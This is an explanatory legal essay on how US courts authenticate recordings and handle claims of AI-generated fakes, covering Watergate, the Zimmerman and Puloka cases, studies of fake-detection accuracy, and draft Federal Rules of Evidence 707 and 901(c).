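The Secret Service bought the recorder on 1 October 1973 and delivered it by 1.15 that afternoon, and on 12 November a technician disabled its recording function. If the panel had identified the right machine, the erasure happened between those dates. The delivery time undermined Woods's account. She said she had worked on the tape for two and a half hours that day, but she reported the buzz to Nixon less than an hour after the recorder arrived. According to TIME, White House records showed that only Woods, Bull and Nixon had access to both tape and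 recorder in that period. But those records were kept so carelessly that FBI agents started again from the day of the recording.

Nobody confessed to the erasure, and prosecutors never charged anyone with it. Nixon testified to a grand jury in 1975 that he thought it was an accident (Drogin, *Nixon testimony sheds little light on missing tape mystery*). Nobody has recovered the conversation. The National Archives invited specialists to try recovering sound from test tapes, which it had recorded on an original White House Sony and erased on Woods's Uher. The Archives gave up after two rounds, and later commissioned forensic tests on Haldeman's two pages of notes from the meeting.

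### When the custodian has a stake

A chain of custody usually depends on the word of whoever kept the item. Courts accept the word of a police evidence clerk or a shop's engineer partly because an opponent can question the witness, and partly because a superior or another agency can check the records. Nixon wrote to the Senate in July 1973 that the tapes were, and would remain, under his "sole personal control". His staff kept the logs after 18 July, his lawyers offered the explanations, and the people with access worked for him. A certificate from the White House would have been only as reliable as the White House itself, whose honesty was in dispute.

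The panel could work without trusting the custodian only because the court had the original tape. A copy would have carried the buzz, but not the physical pattern that the erase head left on the reel. A duplicate was good enough in Amyda's case, but the Watergate tape shows what a court can lose by accepting one when the custodian is suspect. Digital files are harder to authenticate because, as Acoustics Today explains, someone can alter and resave a file without leaving a physical trace. Examiners have looked for substitutes, such as comparing hum in a recording with the small changes in a power grid's frequency over time. A signed log could also help, but if the suspect institution holds the signing key, the court still has to trust that institution.

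### Spoliation

The White House argued that the erasure did not prove the lost words were incriminating. That was true, but courts have a rule for spoliation, which is the loss or destruction of evidence by someone who had a duty to keep it. A court may infer, or let a jury infer, that the evidence was unfavourable to the party that had it. In the English case *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as stones of the finest quality. Otherwise, the goldsmith would have profited from making the jewel impossible to value.

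Modern federal courts are more cautious about lost digital evidence in civil cases. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act on the loss only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and it cannot be restored or replaced. Even then, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was careless but harmed the other side, the judge may order milder remedies.

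Jurors must also draw the inference against the right person. Haldeman later stood trial for the Watergate cover-up with others, including the former attorney general John Mitchell, but the erasure apparently happened after both had left their posts. Telling jurors to hold it against Mitchell would have punished him for something someone in the White House did in the autumn of 1973. Nixon was the natural target because he claimed sole control of the tapes, but he resigned in August 1974 and received a pardon, so no criminal jury had to consider the inference against him.

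In the case of the anonymous phone video, suppose the police force's body-camera footage from that night has disappeared. The man suing could ask for the inference if the force had a duty to preserve the footage and deleted it to keep it from him. That intent might be hard to prove if the force also runs the system that logs deletions. The officer could not use the same rule merely because the phone video lacked a credential, since neither the man nor his lawyer had destroyed anything.

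## Expert testimony on disputed recordings: Zimmerman, Puloka and AI detectors

The six Watergate specialists worked for the court and reported jointly. More often each side hires its own expert, and the judge must first decide whether the expert's method is sound enough for jurors to hear about. Suppose the officer in the phone video case calls a witness who ran the clip through a detector that classified it as synthetic. Jurors might find that result hard to resist, so the judge's decision on whether to admit it would matter a great deal.

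### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

American courts use one of two tests for expert testimony. The older comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a man accused of murder wanted an expert to testify that changes in his blood pressure under questioning showed he was telling the truth. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to allow it, holding that a scientific method must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Under *Frye*, the judge has to find out whether specialists in the field accept the method, but doesn't have to evaluate the science.

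The Supreme Court replaced this test in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Federal judges must now assess the expert's method itself, considering whether anyone has tested it, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, and whether any standards control its use. General acceptance is still one of the factors. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this duty to experts whose knowledge is technical rather than scientific, which covers most people who analyse recordings.

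Federal courts decide whether to admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, and the expert must use reliable principles and methods and apply them reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also stated that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. An expert's opinion about a recording must therefore meet a higher standard for admission than the recording itself.

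Each state chooses its own test for admitting expert testimony. Most follow Daubert or something close to it, while Washington, New York and California are among those that keep a version of Frye. The two tests can lead to different rulings. A new detector with excellent published results might fail Frye because few examiners use it yet. An old technique that its practitioners all accept might pass Frye even though nobody has measured its error rate, which is roughly how courts admitted bite-mark comparison for decades.

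### The scream in the Zimmerman case

On 26 February 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer in Sanford, Florida, shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed 17-year-old. A neighbour's emergency call recorded someone in the background screaming for help until the shot. Nobody disputed that the recording was genuine, but because Zimmerman claimed self-defence, it mattered who was screaming.

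The prosecution in *State v. Zimmerman* (2013) had two experts. Tom Owen used software that measures acoustic features of two voices and scores how well they match. The usable screaming was shorter than the software required, so he repeated a stretch of it. He also raised the pitch of a sample of Zimmerman's ordinary speech to bring it closer to the scream. He concluded that the voice was not Zimmerman's. Alan Reich relied on close listening and acoustic measurement. He reported hearing words that others could not, including "stop" just before the shot, and attributed that word to Martin.

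The defence answered with four specialists, including Hirotaka Nakasone, the FBI's leading voice examiner. Only about three seconds of the screaming were free of other voices. Researchers had developed and tested voice comparison on ordinary speech. Screaming in terror changes a person's pitch and strains the throat so much that the features the software measures may no longer identify the speaker. Repeating a short sample makes it longer but adds no information.

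Florida still used the Frye test, and Judge Debra Nelson excluded both prosecution experts on 22 June 2013, two days before opening statements. She found no general acceptance of their techniques and no evidence that testing had shown them to be reliable. The second finding is close to a reason for exclusion under Daubert, so the experts would probably have failed that test too.

Jurors still heard the call, along with testimony from people who knew the two voices. Martin's mother and Zimmerman's mother each said the screams were her own son's. Nakasone told the jury that, in these conditions, someone familiar with a voice was better placed to recognise it than an examiner, but he warned that people who listen in a group can influence one another. The jury acquitted Zimmerman. The mothers' evidence was hardly scientific, but jurors could see what each had at stake, and they would have had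 much more trouble spotting the flaws in a match score.

### Sharpened video in Puloka

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), the defence offered the technical evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* recounts that Washington State charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting. A bystander's ten-second smartphone video of the shooting was already in evidence. Puloka claimed self-defence, and his lawyers also wanted to show jurors an AI-sharpened version. Their expert argued that the original was fuzzy and low-resolution, with heavy motion blur.

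The expert had used Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that raises resolution and smooths movement. Ordinary enlargement spreads the existing pixels over a bigger area or averages between neighbours. A program like Topaz is trained on many other videos to learn what sharp footage usually looks like, and it adds detail that could plausibly have produced the blurry input. The result can look much clearer than the original without containing any more information about the event. If a few dark pixels near a man's hand could be a phone or a gun, the software may draw a sharp outline of one or the other.

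Grant Fredericks, the prosecution's forensic video analyst in Puloka, said that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, and that the program had removed information and changed shapes as well as adding detail. The defence expert, who came from video production and had no forensic training, did not know which videos the program had been trained on and agreed that its workings were opaque.

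Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video in March 2024 because the enhancement method lacked wide acceptance in the relevant scientific community, according to Newman (2024) in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*. He took that community to be forensic video analysts, who need a faithful picture, rather than film-makers, who use such software routinely but want a picture that looks good. He also thought the exhibit would confuse the eyewitness testimony and lead to a separate trial about a process that nobody could review. Newman reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the decision, though they expect that courts may accept similar tools as the technology improves.

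Excluding the enhanced video deprived Puloka of little that was certainly real, because the jury could still watch the original. In other cases, jurors may need help making out what a recording shows. The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), a comment from the largest association of American plaintiffs' lawyers, mentions a kidnapping trial in which the jury could not tell whether the man in a distant phone video was the defendant. The court had allowed only enlargement of the video. Sharpening the man's face might have led the jury to an answer, though possibly the wrong one.

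### How well people and AI models spot fakes

Without an acceptable expert, a court might leave the question to jurors, or somebody might suggest asking an AI model. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested both on the same images. Its dataset, SLED-1400, contains 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food, broken screens and receipts. It also contains 1,200 synthetic counterparts, which six image generators produced from an AI model's descriptions of the photographs.

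Each of 136 adults without forensic training judged ten genuine and ten synthetic images. They were right 64.8 per cent of the time, excluding the few "unsure" answers. They mistook 34.6 per cent of the synthetic images for genuine and 35.8 per cent of the genuine photographs for synthetic. They caught 93 per cent of the images from the weakest of the six generators, but only 48.5 per cent of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51 per cent of those from Flux-2-Max, which is no better than chance.

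People had the most trouble with genuine receipts, calling 51.3 per cent of them fake. They often pointed to creases, warping or crooked text, which are normal on cheap thermal paper. Advice to look harder for flaws would probably make this worse. Bystander footage of a beating is also likely to be shaky, blurred and badly lit, and a juror who has learned to treat imperfections as signs of AI could reject it.

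The four general-purpose AI models made the opposite error. None of them classified a genuine photograph as synthetic, but on average they detected only 44.1 per cent of the fakes, and 5.9 per cent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They were most often wrong when their stated confidence was highest. GPT-5.1 was right 65 per cent of the time when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, and 29 per cent of the time at 7. Three older programs built to detect synthetic images did worse, and one detected none of the 1,200 fakes.

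Asking several models doesn't help much, because they tend to fail on the same images. If the four models had made their mistakes independently, about 10 per cent of the fakes would have been missed by all four. The actual figure was 38.8 per cent. If a lawyer told a jury that four AI systems had all judged a photograph real, their agreement would be much closer to one piece of evidence than four. People and models erred on different images more often, so combining them would help, but both were wrong on the same 15.2 per cent of images.

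Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so the exact figures are dated. The participants also differed from a jury. They knew in advance that some images were synthetic, they had no testimony or other exhibits, and almost all of those who explained their answers wrote in Chinese.

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's larger study, *The Authentication Illusion*, covered more kinds of media. According to Legal Theory Blog, its participants were at chance for images and audio and below chance for video and text. The two studies differ on confidence. In SLED-1400, people who felt completely certain were right 82 per cent of the time, and those who felt unsure did far worse. Wang and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Their participants became less sure of themselves after the task, but the drop had little to do with how well each had done. People may be better at judging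 their own reliability on photographs of household objects than across video, sound and text. Until someone resolves the difference, a judge has no good reason to treat a juror's or witness's certainty that a clip "looks fake" as evidence that it is.

### What a detector's flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine files, and that 1 exhibit in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 exhibits, 100 are fake and the detector flags 95 of them. The other 9,900 are genuine, and it flags 495 of those. Only 95 of the 590 flagged exhibits, about 16 per cent, are fake. A witness could truthfully tell the jury that the detector was "95 per cent accurate", and most jurors would take that to mean the flagged clip was 95 per cent likely to be fake.

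The same calculation can be done with odds. A flag is 19 times as likely on a fake as on a genuine file (95 divided by 5), so it multiplies the odds of fakery by 19. Starting odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99. Only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged exhibits are fake, so a clean result is much more reliable here than a flag, mostly because few of the exhibits were fake.

The starting figure of 1 in 100 is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If parties sent exhibits for testing only when they had a specific reason for doubt, perhaps 1 in 5 of those tested would be fake, and about 83 per cent of flags would be correct. That is a good reason to test the exhibits that someone has credibly challenged instead of screening everything. However, if parties learned that they could gain by calling genuine recordings fake, more genuine recordings would go to the detector, and a smaller share of flags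 would be correct.

Real detectors can be much worse than the invented detector. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested three freely available detectors on 2,000 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr by early 2014. The last column below applies the invented rate of 1 fake in 100 to the paper's results.

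| Test | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| First detector in Ali | 85.0% | 16.8% | 5% |
| Second detector | 79.1% | 5.5% | 13% |
| Third detector | 7.5% | 0.05% | 60% |
| At least two of the three agree | 69.5% | 1.7% | 30% |

The third detector's 60 per cent figure is based on a single false flag, so it could easily be wrong. Requiring two detectors to agree removed most of the false flags but meant missing three fakes in ten. Requiring all three to agree removed every false flag but caught only 6.5 per cent of the fakes.

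A commercial detector from Hive did better, catching 84 per cent of the fakes and flagging none of the 200 genuine photographs Ali gave it. But with a sample that small, it could still wrongly flag up to about 1.8 per cent of genuine photographs (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). At that rate, if 1 exhibit in 100 were fake, fewer than a third of the exhibits it flagged would be fake. The genuine photographs were also at least twelve years old, and a detector might flag pictures from modern phones more often because the phones process them heavily.

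### The New Hampshire acquittal

New Hampshire prosecutors had to prove that a recording was fake, whereas in most of the cases so far someone had to show that one was genuine. A state law in force since January 2025 makes it a felony to create, distribute or present a deepfake of an identifiable person for certain harmful purposes. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that Jaxen Cole, 21, faced two counts over an audio likeness of a Laconia police officer, John Skehan, dated 14 February 2025. A court spokesperson confirmed that this was the first case under the law. Cole pleaded not guilty.

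The jury acquitted him in September 2026 (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, links the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated now that synthetic media is so hard to tell from real media.

The jurors could have acquitted even if they were sure the audio was fake. The New Hampshire statute, as published by the state legislature, requires prosecutors to prove both that the defendant acted knowingly and that he or she meant to embarrass, harass, defame or otherwise harm the person imitated. Because juries don't give reasons, the verdict doesn't establish that the audio was genuine, or even that the jurors doubted it was synthetic.

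The difficulty Sandle describes is still real. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a detector's flag may fall well short of that on its own, as the arithmetic above shows. Better evidence would usually come from outside the file, such as the account that made the clip, the source recording used to copy the voice, messages about the plan, or a reliable record showing that the officer was elsewhere. Prosecutors often build ordinary forgery cases the same way. The officer could also deny having said the words, but so might someone who had said them and regretted it.

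### Draft Rule 707

Rule 702 applies only when a party calls an expert. A party could instead have a paralegal upload a clip to a detector and read out the score, or attach a Rule 902(13) certificate to the printout. The opponent would then have no witness to cross-examine who could explain the score. Draft Rule 707 would hold such evidence to Rule 702's reliability requirements.

The advisory committee published a first version in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026 after public comment. The revised draft, which Furman sets out, covers evidence that is a product of artificial intelligence, is offered without an expert, and would fall under Rule 702 if a human witness gave it. The proponent must meet the same four requirements that apply to expert testimony and give the other side reasonable notice. Ordinarily the proponent must also provide an expert to explain how the system reliably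 produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate.

The draft note lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represents the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case;
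- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for example through research licences;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose.

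The Zimmerman and Puloka experts would have struggled with the second of these. No one had shown that Owen's software could match a scream to speech, or that Topaz could recover detail from a blurred video of a shooting. The question about access matters most to an opponent with little money. If a company lets only its customers run a detector, or forbids them to publish tests, the man with the phone video cannot find out how often it flags genuine night-time footage.

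The note advises judges to exclude a result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it, though an expert may overcome the problem by describing the system's training and showing low error rates. It also suggests warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it. A certificate under Rule 902(13) would no longer be enough.

The committee received 59 written comments on the first version. Three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. The American Association for Justice objected that the version's phrase "machine-generated" evidence would cover surveillance video, location data, lorry drivers' electronic logs and hospital records, and that judges might hold Daubert hearings on evidence they now admit every day. It also asked how a self-taught system that cannot explain its output could ever satisfy Rule 702,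 and doubted that experts would always understand machine learning better than other witnesses.

The May draft partly resolves the first objection by replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". The rule's scope is still somewhat uncertain, because the definition of AI covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, and many phones use AI to process video as they record it. A judge would probably still find that phone video falls outside the rule, because a passer-by describing the same scene would not be giving an expert opinion.

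Some other critics wanted to require an expert every time, fearing that the rule would become a way to introduce AI evidence without one. Others thought this too strict, since good validation tests might be enough. Several commenters wanted to wait for problems to appear, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier argue that the committee's AI drafts would not address much of the problem. They want judges to routinely consider technical screening, provenance, custody and expert help once an opponent gives a specific reason for doubt, without treating any one tool as decisive.

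In May the committee decided against publishing the revision and planned to put it before technologists and lawyers at its autumn meeting. That meeting, in October 2026, did not produce a rule that courts can use. Law360 reports that the effort has stalled over concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI, and that officials are close to shelving it. The revised text would need a new round of public comment. Judging by the timetable the committee discussed in May, a rule published in the summer of 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

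### Detector verdicts and signature checks under the draft

A detector's result would almost certainly fall under Rule 707, because the software predicts whether a file is synthetic, and a person who gave the same opinion after examining the file would be an expert. Whoever offers the result would have to prove that the detector is reliable. Before using its flag against the phone video, the officer would need to show that it works on compressed, badly lit phone footage. A good score on clean studio clips would not be enough. The man suing would have the same duty if he offered a result suggesting that the video was real.

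A signature check on a Content Credential runs a fixed calculation on the file, the signature and the signer's public key, and infers nothing from training data. Anyone who repeats it with the same inputs gets the same answer. The committee chose the narrower wording partly to leave out routine items such as emails and phone extractions, so a court would probably treat the check as an ordinary process under Rules 901(b)(9) and 902(13). The calculation itself needs little further scrutiny. But the tool also reports whether the signer is on a trust list, which depends on somebody's decision about whom to trust. The audit questions in the draft note would be useful there, though the draft as written would not require a judge to ask them.

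Watermark readers are harder to classify. Some use a trained model to estimate whether a hidden pattern is present, which looks like a prediction. Ali tested OpenAI's checker for SynthID, a watermark that Google developed, on 200 of the AI images and 200 of the genuine ones. It found the mark in 36 of the AI images and none of the genuine ones. OpenAI seems to have begun adding the mark only on 25 April 2026, partway through the week when people posted the images, so most of the misses were probably files that never carried it. A party offering a positive result would rely mainly on the checker's low rate of false alarms.

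Even if the committee adopted Rule 707, it would control only what jurors hear. A judge ruling on admissibility can consider evidence the jury can't, so a detector score that jurors never saw might still persuade the judge to exclude a genuine recording. Draft Rule 901(c) would have judges make more of these decisions.

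## When a party says the video is a deepfake: Tesla, Mendones and draft Rule 901(c)

Courts rarely ask whether a recording is fake until somebody questions it, and questioning it can take very little effort. The officer in the phone video case could just say that the clip might be a deepfake. American courts have usually required a party who says this to point to something specific. They have much less experience with parties who do, and draft Rule 901(c) mainly addresses those cases.

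### Elon Musk's recorded statements

Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. His family sued Tesla, and their lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk, the chief executive, about recorded public statements on what the system could do. In one of them, a 2016 interview, he said that two Tesla models could already drive more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers objected that Musk could not recall the details and that he, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes.

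Tesla's lawyers did not say that any particular recording was fake. In a tentative order in April 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker of the Santa Clara County Superior Court called their argument "deeply troubling". She reasoned that accepting it would let famous people say anything in public and then disown it by saying it might be a deepfake. Her order called for Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours about whether he had made the statements. Tesla settled with the family a year later, just before trial.

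Her remedy required no software, because the person who best knew whether the recordings were real worked for the party casting doubt on them. The lawyer for the man in the phone video case could use the same method and ask the officer under oath, before trial, whether he is the person on the screen. Nobody asked the officers that in Vazquez's case. The officer could lie, but he would risk a perjury charge. The method works less well in criminal cases, where a defendant can refuse to answer.

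### What lawyers may tell the jury

Guy Reffitt was the first person to stand trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. At his trial in March 2022, his lawyer suggested that video used against him could be a deepfake, but produced no evidence that anyone had altered it. The judge, Dabney Friedrich, left the jury to weigh the suggestion. Jurors also heard from a police officer who had confronted Reffitt and from Reffitt's son, who had secretly recorded him talking about that day. They convicted him on all five counts within hours.

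With that much other evidence, the jury had little reason to take the suggestion seriously. An anonymous clip supported by one passer-by would leave more room for doubt, so it matters whether a judge will let a lawyer make the suggestion. The note to draft Rule 901(c), which Furman reproduces, relies on two cases. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show jurors how easily someone can fake a text message. The appeals court agreed that the trial judge could exclude the demonstration under Rule 403, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and a federal court in New York overturned the judgment in the defendant's favour.

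Peterson and Lee might both limit the officer's lawyer. Under Peterson, he could not show the jury an app that generates police videos unless he could connect it to this clip. Under Lee, he could not tell them in closing that the clip was fabricated if nothing in the record supported that. These limits don't cover what a police spokesman tells reporters, and in court they depend on the judge enforcing them. In Amyda's case the defence argued throughout the trial that the video might be fake, and Iowa's Court of Appeals treated the question as one of weight. A federal judge in California took a similar view in *United States v. Martinez* (2026), telling a defendant who alleged that wiretap recordings were fabricated that he could take his arguments to the jury.

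### The fabricated witness in Mendones

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs offered video of a woman named Geri Haas making statements that supported their case. Judge Victoria Kolakowski found that two of the exhibits, 6A and 6C, were generated by AI.

The agenda book that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) prepared for its May meeting quotes the judge's reasons at length. She compared the disputed exhibits with exhibit 36, a video of the real Haas, and found that the accent, rhythm, volume, word choice and gestures were all different. The figures in the disputed exhibits spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a person would, and moved their mouths out of time with the words. A still image that supposedly came from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background, which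 indicated that somebody had pasted him in. According to an NBC News report in the same agenda book, the data attached to one video listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but the plaintiffs' account of the video required features that first appeared on the iPhone 15.

The judge dismissed the whole case, a terminating sanction she chose partly to show other litigants that the court would not tolerate deepfaked evidence. It is a severe deterrent, but only for people who expect to get caught. Capra, the committee's reporter, called these some of the worst deepfakes ever made, and a better generator would remove most of the visual clues. The comparison with exhibit 36 and the wrong phone model are likely to remain useful for longer, since a forger can improve the picture and still get the surrounding facts wrong.

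Kolakowski also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. She did not have to, because the two obvious fakes were enough to end the case. If the plaintiffs had left those two out, she would have had to decide about the rest with the same resources.

### An indictment in Texas

A federal case in western Texas went further before anyone exposed the fabrication. According to researchers' notes on the court file, published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, and the government used it to obtain an indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later asked the court to dismiss the case, and the docket does not include a reason. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the facts came out in open court only at his sentencing in *United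 States v. Hernandez* in January 2026.

Nobody has established that AI made the recordings, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, a consultant's essay on the draft rule. Brinsa adds that nothing public suggests a forensic examination detected the fabrication. An edited or staged recording could have caused the same harm.

Authentication rules could not have prevented the indictment, because the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to grand juries, which decide whether to indict. The accused person's lawyer is also not in the room to object. The informant had a motive to please the government, which had its own reason to want the evidence to be true. The best protection before an indictment is for investigators to check what an informant gives them, including the device it came from.

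### What 931 judges reported

The Texas case reached the rule-makers because one judge mentioned it in a survey. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge and the judges of two specialised courts. Of these, 931 (45 per cent) replied, and fifteen said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake.

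Ten of the fifteen judges had seen one challenge across 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Of the thirteen district and magistrate judges in the group, nine had seen challenges only in civil cases. Some of the challenges may not have concerned deepfakes. The researchers could trace only four cases, and one of those was over a zoomed-in clip of a video already in evidence.

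The researchers also asked what a party should have to show before the judge looks into a claim of fakery. Among judges who had never faced one, 745 of 905 would require some initial showing, and 679 of them described it:

| What the judge would want first | Share of the 679 answers |
|---|---|
| Some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit or a technical finding | 42% |
| A reason for suspicion that goes beyond speculation | 35% |
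| More information from the party offering the item | 4% |
| Expert evidence | 3% |
| Sworn testimony | 3% |
| It would depend on the case | 6% |
| Unsure or other | 7% |

More than a third would therefore accept a good reason without any evidence, which is less than draft Rule 901(c) demands. The judges who had faced a challenge were less strict. Eight had required an initial showing and nine had not. (Two judges who skipped the first question answered this one.) Only five of the fifteen wanted to amend the authentication rules, compared with 55 per cent of the judges without that experience. Fifteen judges are too few for a firm conclusion, but they do not seem to have found the present rules unworkable.

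The survey counted challenges, and some of the challenged evidence may have been genuine. It would also have missed fakes that nobody questioned and disputes over videos that ended in a plea or settlement without reaching the judge. More than half of the judges did not reply, and the survey did not cover state courts, which hear most family disputes and most criminal cases. In the NBC News report, Judge Erica Yew of Santa Clara County said that she knew of no central place for courts to record fabricated evidence and thought it was much more common than public reports suggest.

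### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

The committee's draft would apply when a party claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part". The officer, as the opponent of the phone video, would first have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone had used generative AI to fabricate it. Until he did, the judge would not hold an inquiry, and the ordinary test in Rule 901(a) would apply.

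If the officer succeeded, the burden would shift to the man suing, as the video's proponent, to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. A passer-by's testimony can satisfy Rule 901(a), but according to the note to the draft, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake may fool such a witness. If the judge was persuaded, the jury would see the video, and the officer could still show them his evidence that it was fabricated. At the May meeting, Furman compared this to the way courts treat disputed confessions, which a judge screens and a defendant can then attack before the jury.

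Furman's written report to the parent committee misstates the second step. It says that once the opponent has made an initial showing, "the opponent must prove authenticity", but the draft puts that burden on the proponent. Capra's memo for the same meeting makes the reverse mistake in one place, giving the proponent the burden of raising the challenge. A lawyer who relied on either summary instead of the draft would assign a burden to the wrong party.

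Draft Rule 901(c) would also cover items that normally need no supporting witness, such as newspapers. The challenger would have to give the other parties reasonable notice before trial unless the court ordered otherwise. The draft defines generative AI as a system that imitates the structure of its input data to create synthetic content.

That definition is likely to cause trouble. The committee chose "generative" on the advice of Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, who argued that the wider term "artificial intelligence" would expose ordinary sharpening and transcription tools to needless challenges. But the program in *Puloka* sharpened video by inventing plausible detail, so one tool can both sharpen and generate. The definition also leaves out fakes made without generative AI. If the Texas informant had used ordinary editing software, the draft would not have applied to his recordings,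 and the accused could hardly have known which tool he used. At the May meeting, Furman asked whether the rule should cover every kind of fakery, which would remove the need for a definition. Capra replied that this would disturb settled law, for example on social media posts.

### The case for a higher standard

Capra's main argument for the draft is that, under the current threshold, a well-founded deepfake claim has almost no effect on admissibility. *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a Virginia dispute over a settlement, illustrates the problem. One side offered a recording of a telephone call, and the other said the voice was a deepfake. The federal judge held a hearing and found the recording authentic based on testimony from someone who knew the speaker's voice. Such a witness would probably also mistake a good clone for the speaker. Under the draft, if the party denying the call had first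 produced evidence of fabrication, that testimony would ordinarily not have been enough.

A second argument is that some courts have started to demand too much without any rule to guide them. In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), New York's highest court held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated videos that purported to show an adult abusing a child. The majority observed that one person who had possessed the videos was technically skilled. It gave no weight to the match between the videos and the real room, because most fabricated videos use real images of real places. The dissenting judges objected that the other side had offered no evidence of fabrication, and that the ruling would make every proponent disprove a deepfake. One of them, Judge Singas, considered draft Rule 901(c) the better approach.

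Eight months later the Iowa Supreme Court accepted almost the same kind of proof from the woman in Amyda's case. The New York majority was right that a familiar room has become weaker evidence, but it drew a much harsher conclusion than Iowa did. Draft Rule 901(c) would take a middle course, accepting a matching room as sufficient until the opponent produces a specific reason to think the video is fake.

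Capra also expects judges to detect fakes better than jurors because they will see more of them, but this is doubtful. The judges and lawyers in the study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier did no better than anyone else, and of the surveyed judges who had faced a challenge, two-thirds had faced only one. Judges also seldom learn whether a ruling was right, so experience may not teach them much. They do have other advantages, such as time before trial, the freedom to consider inadmissible material and the power to appoint an expert.

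### The case against it

The Department of Justice told the committee in May that the draft was not ready and that existing rules were adequate. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, predicted that the rule would encourage parties to raise deepfake claims and that prosecutors would routinely have to hire experts. She also thought judges would excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, because notice reveals trial strategy. Other members pointed out that courts have long handled forgeries and that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime.

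Shapiro also asked how an opponent could ever make the first showing if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but said evidence of a file's origin, such as its place on a device among other genuine items, could be enough. Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant might make the first showing just by swearing he was not the person in the video. The officer could sign such a statement in five minutes, and if a judge accepted it, the man suing would have to meet the higher standard before the jury could see his clip. The draft does not settle which of them is right, because "sufficient to support a finding" leaves the judge to decide whether a bare denial is enough.

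In a memo dated 15 September 2026, Capra proposed adding a list of facts that could support the first showing. Brinsa reports eight of them. For each one, the right-hand column below describes what is often true of a genuine bystander clip.

| Fact on the proposed list | Could it be true of a genuine clip? |
|---|---|
| Missing or odd metadata | Yes. Messaging apps often remove it. |
| Inconsistent timestamps | Yes. Saving or forwarding a file can change its dates. |
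| Unexplained edits or compression marks | Yes. People trim clips, and apps compress them. |
| No original file, only a copy | Yes. An anonymous sender keeps the phone. |
| Gaps in custody that allowed tampering | Yes, for almost any clip from a stranger. |
| Glitches in the sound or its timing | Sometimes, on a cheap phone or after conversion. |
| The proponent is known to use generative AI tools | Yes. Very many people use them for other things. |
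| Independent evidence that contradicts the item | Seldom, unless that evidence is wrong. |

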